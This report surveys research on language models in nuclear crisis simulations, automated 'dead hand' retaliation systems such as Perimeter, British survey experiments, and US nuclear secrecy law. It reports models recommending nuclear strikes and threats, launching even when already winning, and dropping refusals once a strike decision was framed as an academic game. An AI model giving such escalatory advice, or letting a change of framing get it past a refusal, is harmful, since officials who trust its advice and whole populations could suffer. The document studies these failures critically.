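*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as leaders of invented countries. Each simulation had eight countries and used one of three scenarios. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, among other actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally used extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

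*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. Some models were more aggressive than others, and their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state the team's decisions. The simulated players hardly interacted in these discussions, and the models failed to reflect the experts' backgrounds and preferences.

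### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games across seven scenarios, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

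The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
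|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure for tactical nuclear use could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counted every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, and two of the higher actions are threats against the enemy's cities or homeland. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides signaled that they might use nuclear weapons, a much milder step than using them.

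The rules also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the scale, never down. If a model only threatened the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons, any such accident meant that it used them. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and notes, as Payne does, that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

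The models mostly justified nuclear use as protecting their reputation or avoiding defeat. Claude argued that accepting an opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally." GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a blog post about the study, Payne writes that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although he had reminded them of its effects.

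No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action the models chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

### The same model under different rules

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler game. Nine models each advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against a country that had none. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win and that no retaliation was possible. Launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether the adviser's country was losing, tied or already winning, and ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs of every version, even when their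 side would have won anyway.

The third experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had no winner. This project of CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The models advised real nuclear-armed states and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

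GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that can win by launching, with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power in a crisis of 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games, counting strategic threats |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power in a crisis of up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games, counting strategic threats |
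| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one experiment and single answers in another. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Repeated turns could therefore account for the results in games without a deadline, but not for eight out of eight. They don't explain Touchent's result, because each model in that game made only one decision.

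### Do the models treat the crisis as fiction?

A model that treats a crisis as a game may choose what the game rewards, even if it would advise a real government differently. Touchent's preparations somewhat support this objection. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

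The refusals are only partly reassuring because military staffs also work with exercises and hypothetical cases. An officer who accurately described such a task could get past a refusal without meaning to.

Payne's models were also playing characters. His prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its own behavior. Some of the reasons the models gave may have come from the prompts. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude in 14 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that any of them would act the same way if it had reason to believe the crisis was real.

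### Goals, menus and wording

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, got a different result from Payne's. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

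League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. They don't claim to have proved it, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in its free-form moves as well as its goals.

Payne's rules are consistent with their suspicion. The rules rewarded the more forceful side with territory, and a threat of strategic attack had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the side with more territory at the deadline won everything. The prompt for a second scenario included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the prompt for a third included "all options must be considered." All three all-out nuclear wars took place in the second and third scenarios.

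Payne argues that his prompts did not determine the outcome, because the same prompts produced very different behavior. But the prompts could have pushed all three models toward escalation and still left differences between them. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios that had them. The contrast between one game in six and eight in eight is unlikely to be due to chance, but fear of an imminent attack may explain it as well as the deadline does.

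A menu could also distort the results by leaving out what a model would prefer to do. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Payne's menu included concessions, so a lack of peaceful options cannot explain his results, although a model that conceded would have lost territory.

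The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In the version of Touchent's game where its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the prompt was in English and told the model to reason in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent. The prompt didn't mention morality or civilians, but the model often raised them in Japanese. In the original English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17.

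Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), is that language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts in private. This explanation fits the frequent nuclear threats that Jensen and colleagues found. But if training alone made models eager to use nuclear weapons, they should have used them more often in that experiment too.

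League and Dawson propose a direct test in which one model plays the same scenario a few hundred times while researchers vary only the goals and the form of the moves.

### Advice without a human benchmark

Armed forces would use these models as advisers, so a person could reject a reckless recommendation. The researchers agree that people should make nuclear decisions. Payne writes that no one proposes leaving these decisions to language models, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes doing so.

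Bad advice can still do harm, especially if automation bias makes officials slow to question it. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would have no sign that asking again might produce a different answer. None of these experiments measured how officials in a nuclear crisis respond to such advice.

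It is also unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people, because the studies that offered nuclear options (Rivera, Payne, Touchent and Jensen) had no human players, and Lamparth and colleagues, who did have human players, offered no nuclear options. Payne contrasts his models with leaders since 1945, who have never used nuclear weapons against another nuclear power, but he suggests that this record may partly reflect luck and that human restraint might fail under enough pressure. If so, the record is a weak benchmark for the models.

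Human wargames, such as the cyber-weapon game that Schneider and colleagues ran, could provide a better comparison if researchers gave people and models the same scenario.

For now, such games are most useful for finding faults in the models. A single run in which a model threatens to destroy cities shows that it can recommend doing so, but a hundred calm runs cannot show that it never will. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games played only by language models provide data about those models, not about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war.

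### Should planners use models to study escalation?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, wants American planners to use language models to help judge how far they could go in a war with China before China used nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he says people must never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he thinks a model could help planners if it included profiles of Chinese leaders, their likely goals, the forces on both sides and how much each side had at stake.

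He imagines asking how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give these chances:

- 68 percent for large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- 20 percent for no response
- 10 percent for a nuclear strike on Guam
- 2 percent for a nuclear strike on Hawaii

If the President ordered a nuclear response to Chinese nuclear use, the model could also estimate which strike was most likely to end the war and which might provoke a full-scale nuclear attack. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. Peters concludes that if models can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, refusing to use them would be irresponsible.

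The experiments give little reason to trust such percentages. Running the Hainan question 1,000 times would give a margin of about 2 percentage points around the model's combined 12 percent estimate of a nuclear response. That margin would measure the software's consistency, not how likely China is to respond that way. League and Dawson likewise argue that repetition cannot reveal a bias that every run shares. Changing the question's wording could shift the estimate by more than the margin. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8 percentage points.

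The models do take account of differences between countries. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But Peters's planners need to know whether China would keep that pledge while losing a war.

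In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay values AI simulations for mapping the possible paths of a crisis, a more modest use than forecasting. He describes hundreds of simulated runs of concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a country was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and it usually stayed limited. Keay's exercises with human players suggested the same pattern. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had given the model doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, and it may have repeated ideas from that material.

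Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe. One of his concerns is that the same kind of model may both choose a country's move and determine its outcome, so that the model's assumptions become facts in the game.

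Planners could test Peters's condition, that models predict better than people, for some conventional reactions. They could record a model's forecasts of how governments will respond to sanctions, exercises or limited strikes, and compare them with what happens. The events would have to be new, since a model may just repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation. Good results would not show that a model can predict nuclear reactions, for which there are no outcomes to check. A list of possible Chinese responses is therefore safer to give a commander than a percentage for each, because staff can judge for themselves whether a response is plausible.

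## Does handing retaliation to a machine make a nuclear threat more credible?

A computer that launches nuclear weapons automatically could make a threat more believable, because it would carry out a strike that a leader would have good reason to call off. This also makes it dangerous to the country that owns it. The theory dates from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built something close to such a machine. Experiments in Britain in 2023 and 2024 tested how people respond to automated threats, with mixed results.

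### The threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling explained brinkmanship with two mountain climbers tied together. One climber wants something from the other but can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Governments can make this kind of threat in a nuclear crisis by putting their forces on high alert, which makes an accident or a hasty decision more likely.

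The chance does not have to be large. Suppose a country would gain 10 by crossing a red line, meaning an act its opponent has threatened to punish, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. It should hold back if

chance of a strike × 1,000 > 10

This is true once the chance exceeds 1 percent. At 0.5 percent the expected loss is only 5, so crossing the line still pays.

Reaching even 1 percent may be hard if a person makes the final decision, because the opponent can expect a sensible leader to accept a modest loss rather than risk a devastating nuclear reply. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several ways leaders try to tie their hands, such as making threats in public or giving junior officers authority to launch, but all of these still require somebody to choose to fire. A computer weighs the consequences of retaliation only if its programmers tell it to. Schwartz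 and Horowitz compare switching it on to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

An automated system can deter an opponent who isn't sure it exists. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that a human leader would fire and a 90 percent chance that an automated system would. If it sees a 1 percent chance that the system is switched on, its estimate of the overall chance of a strike rises to about 1.4 percent (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005), which is enough to make crossing the line not worth the risk. This assumes that leaders multiply small probabilities by enormous losses. Some may instead treat a 1 percent chance as zero.

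### What the threatener risks

An automatic system can also launch when nobody has crossed a red line. If the chance of an accidental launch is 0.1 percent a day, the chance of at least one over a 30-day crisis is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. Over a year it is about 31 percent.

If a nuclear reply would also inflict a loss of 1,000 on the threatener, leaving the machine on for a month carries an expected loss of about 30. A prize worth 10 would justify leaving it on for only about ten days, even if the threat were certain to work. If the daily risk were a hundred times smaller, the expected loss for the month would fall to about 0.3, and the gamble might look attractive. But a government could hardly know which figure applied to its own system. To be 95 percent confident that the daily risk was below 0.1 percent, engineers would have to run the system, disconnected from the weapons, for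 about 3,000 days without a false launch order. Even those eight years of data would come mostly from peacetime, so they would provide little evidence about the risk in a crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the risk of an accident could help the threatener by frightening the opponent into backing down. But this risk gives the opponent a reason to back down only if doing so makes an accident less likely, for instance because the threatener then switches the machine off. An opponent that expected an accident either way might even attack the system before it could fire.

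### How Perimeter reportedly worked

The Soviet system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, addressed a different problem. Soviet planners were less worried that Washington would doubt their will to retaliate than that an American first strike would kill the leaders before they could give the order. Perimeter was meant to preserve the ability to retaliate. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described it in December 1992 to researchers working under a Pentagon contract. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published his account along with those of other Soviet officials. Combined with later descriptions, it gives this sequence:

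1. Soviet leaders switch the system on during a crisis. Korobushin said it stayed off at other times.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, radioactivity, shocks in the ground and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership. If it can, the leaders keep control.
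4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets from heavily protected silos.
6. The rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and send launch codes to the surviving Soviet missiles, which then fire.

The Soviet military appears to have tested the last two steps on November 13, 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, near the Volga, and an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan about 40 minutes later. Western satellites observed the launch, but it attracted little attention.

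The main dispute is about step 4. Korobushin told his interviewer there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years working on missiles and their control systems, contradicted him nine months later. Surikov said he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and the Communist Party official in charge of the arms industry had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down, and the trigger was never built. According to Surikov, Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

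Surikov's version seems more likely because it is more specific and he had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. It also fits other descriptions. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers who would launch the command rockets. An account posted on Daily Kos (2009), a US political site, gives three or four officers and a checklist: the switch is on, contact with the leadership is lost, and there is evidence of nuclear strikes. According to the same account, Soviet planners considered removing the officers but decided this was too risky. However, both interview records rest on notes rather than recordings. Podvig (2025) warns in *False alarms and incidents* that the Soviet record on nuclear accidents is fragmentary and relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and the evidence on Perimeter has the same weakness.

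If the officers were there, Perimeter was an extreme form of delegation. They would have had little to decide if they followed the checklist, but they could have refused to launch, or noticed that something other than an attack had cut the communication lines. Neither Moscow nor an opponent could have been sure whether they would obey.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This holds only if the system waits for actual explosions, as Perimeter reportedly did. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders would have waited. Korobushin said that the main aim of the control systems he oversaw was to launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack, and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Perimeter therefore looks more like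 a backup to launch on warning than a replacement for it.

Russia apparently still has Perimeter. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither statement shows how much of it is automatic today. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone who did not know about it.

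### The case for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated response of its own. They start from the shrinking time between warning and impact. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. On Blair's timeline, officers might still be trying to reach the President at minute 6. Stealthy cruise missiles could also get close before any sensor detected them.

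Lowther and McGiffin consider three other ways out:

- The United States could make its forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. This would be expensive, and it accepts that many Americans would die before the country responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they consider contrary to American values.
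- It could place nuclear missiles close to its rivals, so that they too would have only minutes to react and might agree to arms control. If one rival refused, an arms race would follow.

Their fourth option is to use AI. The President would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and software would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) makes the proposal more concrete. After an election, the new President would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up warning and remind the President which chosen response best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. During a crisis, the President could switch to automatic mode and tell the opponent. Several programs of different designs would perform each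 task, and if their outputs differed, a person would have to step in.

The most persuasive part of this case is that the President would still decide how to retaliate, but would do so in peacetime. Military staffs rehearse nuclear war regularly, but according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part. During an attack, a president would face the decision for the first time, perhaps while being rushed to a bunker. One who had spent days on it beforehand would probably choose better, and might reject responses that looked acceptable only in a panic. An enemy could also no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the President before the order went out.

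Most of these benefits do not require automatic launch. The President could rehearse and record preferences in advance, and manual mode would present those choices during an attack. Automatic mode also protects against the loss of the President and, if the opponent believes in it, makes the threat more credible.

### Replies to the proposal

O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that Lowther and McGiffin exaggerate the new threat. Russia's Avangard, a glide vehicle launched on a missile, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead but slower over long distances, so leaders would have more warning. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not a command center in Nebraska. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington from near the coast. O'Brien thinks Russia designed these weapons mainly to get past American missile defenses. His argument is stronger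 for Avangard and Poseidon than for stealthy cruise missiles, which he accepts could still arrive with little warning.

The larger disagreement is about whether speed matters. Horowitz told Field that a country able to retaliate after an attack can tolerate less warning. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but launching faster would not stop the incoming warheads. A faster launch protects American cities only if the threat of it deters an attack that submarines at sea would not have deterred.

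O'Brien also doubts that software could understand a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. In a conventional war, the enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some sensors and communications links. If the system treated silence as a sign of attack, a conventional strike on a radar could start a nuclear war. If it ignored such losses, an enemy might be able to disable it before attacking.

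The American proposal is also more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of approaching weapons, before any had exploded, whereas Perimeter reportedly needed evidence of explosions as well as a loss of contact. Waiting for explosions would make an American system safer but would give up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want.

Requiring several programs to agree reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real attacks. If three programs each give a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and their errors are independent, all three will give a false alarm together once in a billion checks. But if each detects 99 percent of real attacks, all three will agree on only about 97 percent. A person would have to step in for the other 3 percent, and the President might be dead or out of contact, which is the situation the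 system exists to handle. Training all three on the same simulated attacks would also weaken the protection against false alarms by making their errors less independent, as it would with satellite and radar models.

A system that matches an attack to a choice made in peacetime could also select the wrong response. Suppose a president has chosen a large response to an attack on American missile bases, imagining a war that Russia had deliberately begun. Years later, one Russian submarine commander fires at those bases without orders, and Moscow calls to say so. The sensor data might closely match the scenario, though the president would almost certainly want a different response. Software can compare the number, origin and direction of the missiles, but the reason for the launch may matter more.

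Less drastic measures could deal with the loss of the President. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, sealed orders for submarine commanders like Britain's, and midair refueling for the President's aircraft. Sealed orders come closest to a dead hand, since they too record a leader's decision in advance. But a commander who opens them has hours or days to find out whether the country has been destroyed.

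The proposal also leaves the credibility problem partly unsolved. A president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back, and an opponent may hope the president will. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing, but nobody could then stop a mistaken launch.

### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation than retaliation for a nuclear attack. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty obligation to help defend. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

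In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use nuclear weapons by mistake. They also said whether Britain should cross the line.

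| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | 38.5% to 39.1%, not significant |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points |
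| Effect on the perceived chance of an accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | 26.3% to 28.2%, not significant |

The first study supports the theory best. Automation made the threat more believable, and the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. But in the automated version, people read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for the second study. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

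The Members of Parliament (MPs) responded differently. Automation hardly changed their estimate of the chance of nuclear use, yet their willingness to cross the line fell by nine points, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117. The theory's central mechanism is that people back down because they find the threat more credible, and this result does not support that mechanism among politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the study tested. The MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates when a computer was involved, or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

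Chance could also have produced the MPs' result. The published article gives a p-value of about 0.02, so if automation had no effect, about 2 percent of such studies would still find a difference at least this large. The MPs answered three main questions, and with three independent comparisons, at least one would reach that level by chance about 6 percent of the time.

*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier draft of the article that the journal *International Organization* published in January 2026, reports the same main findings but includes details that the article's main text leaves out. Participants first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent. Making the nuclear threat explicit raised that estimate by about four points, and automation added less than one point.

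In the draft, the share of the change due to automation also depends on how the answers are counted. The MPs rated their opposition to crossing the line on a seven-point scale. The explicit threat raised average opposition by 0.39 points and automation raised it by a further 0.18, about a third of the total change. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether MPs supported crossing the line, support was 13.3 points lower under the automated threat than under the vague warning, and automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two thirds. The draft gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the nine-point difference and the article gives 0.02, perhaps because the draft tested for a change in only one direction.

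In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and write that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to expect a launch. The first study found an increase of 12.3 points. They mention a sample of over 1,000 people, so the higher figure may come from the second study.

In the first study, 42 to 47 percent of the public still supported crossing the line, although 56 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after making an explicit threat. On the scale used earlier, someone who saw a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000 would cross only for a gain of more than 500. Some participants may have valued Britain's promise to Estonia that highly. Others probably thought Putin was bluffing, or did not weigh the costs in this way.

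### From a survey answer to a crisis

Members of the public were randomly assigned a version to read, so the experiments are good evidence that an automated threat frightens people more than the same threat under human control. They are weaker evidence of what a government would do. Participants lost nothing by backing down, and they had no allies to consult and no opponent who might react. Like the public, most MPs would have no direct part in a government's decision.

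The 2025 draft cites an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which members of the public and elites, such as politicians and officials, responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. That is a reason to take the public samples seriously, but in this case the MPs did not share the public's belief that automation made nuclear use or an accident much more likely.

The survey also took the machine's existence as given, although whether it exists would probably be the most important question in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a government could hardly prove it had automated its weapons. It would not share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. It would also have a reason to bluff, because a false claim might bring the same advantage without the danger of an accident. They think opponents would be more likely to believe a government that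 was losing a war, or a dictator known to distrust his own generals.

People may also act differently from how they expect to. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they did trust it, and afterwards they told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none.

Soviet leaders rehearsed the decision to retaliate in a 1972 exercise. Officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. General Andrian Danilevich, in an interview with Hines and colleagues, recalled that Brezhnev was "visibly terrified". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that when Brezhnev was asked to push a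 button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, he trembled and asked his defense minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

That reaction supports Schelling's point, because an opponent who had seen it might have doubted that Brezhnev would ever fire. But a leader so afraid of nuclear war might also refuse to switch on a machine that could start one by mistake. If Surikov is right, the Soviet high command faced a similar choice after 1984, when it had a finished design for an automatic trigger but kept officers in the bunker.

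## What about nuclear command is secret, and under what rules?

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers. The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command system, including the President's sole authority to order a launch, the names and costs of major programs, and the rough sequence of events in an attack. It withholds the war plans, the procedures that prove an order is genuine, and the weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

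Two bodies of law govern secrecy about nuclear weapons and their command. The Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can change, mainly covers information about the weapons. Most information about command falls under an executive order, which a president can rewrite.

### Weapon data and the Atomic Energy Act

Restricted Data is information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and other special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) requires people to treat new information of this kind as secret until the Department of Energy's head of classification rules on it. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". Work by a private citizen with no government contract can also become Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy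 Secretary of Energy can decide that.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a security clearance and a need to know the information for work. The Department of Energy decides what to declassify. If the data is mainly about the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must also agree, and under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code the President settles any disagreement. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and a leak doesn't declassify it. People with access may not confirm or correct what they read about it in the press.

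Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The two departments can move information into this category if it relates mainly to the military use of weapons, such as where they are deployed. The armed forces can then protect it much like other defense secrets, but may share it with an ally only under a special agreement. The information has no automatic release date.

The Act applies to command mainly through the locks and other controls on the weapons. The Department of Energy sorts its most sensitive weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories. Sigma 14 covers ways someone might detonate a weapon without authority, and Sigma 15 covers the design of the controls that prevent it. An order from the Department of Energy (2010) limits both to people with a verified need to know. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone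 with Sigma 14 access from serving on a two-person team that could get access to a weapon, so that someone who knows how to defeat the controls cannot reach one.

### Command information and the executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set up a uniform system for other national security secrets, and federal rules still cited it in July 2026. Under this order, information about a warning satellite or a command post is classified only after an authorized official decides that its release could damage national security. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how serious that damage would be.

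The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) requires a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know for access to classified information. The agency that classified a record can declassify it, and so can the President. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal to an interagency panel. That panel has no power over Restricted Data, so the Department of Energy decides the final appeal in those cases.

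Historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, such as for a war plan still in effect. But automatic declassification doesn't make the records immediately available to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes a backlog of more than 400 million pages at least 25 years old, which a new National Declassification Center was supposed to clear.

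Special access programs further restrict who can read information about projects that officials consider too sensitive for the ordinary rules alone. A person must be approved for the particular program, sign another agreement and consent to random polygraph tests. A general with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about a program in the next office. The ordinary rules still determine how officials classify and declassify the information.

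Nuclear command has its own handling category, Nuclear Command and Control-Extremely Sensitive Information (NC2-ESI). The Pentagon's manual describes the category's contents only as "certain information" about the command and control of nuclear weapons and refers readers to an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for the rules. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) applies the same protection to material from the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the Cold War plan for nuclear war.

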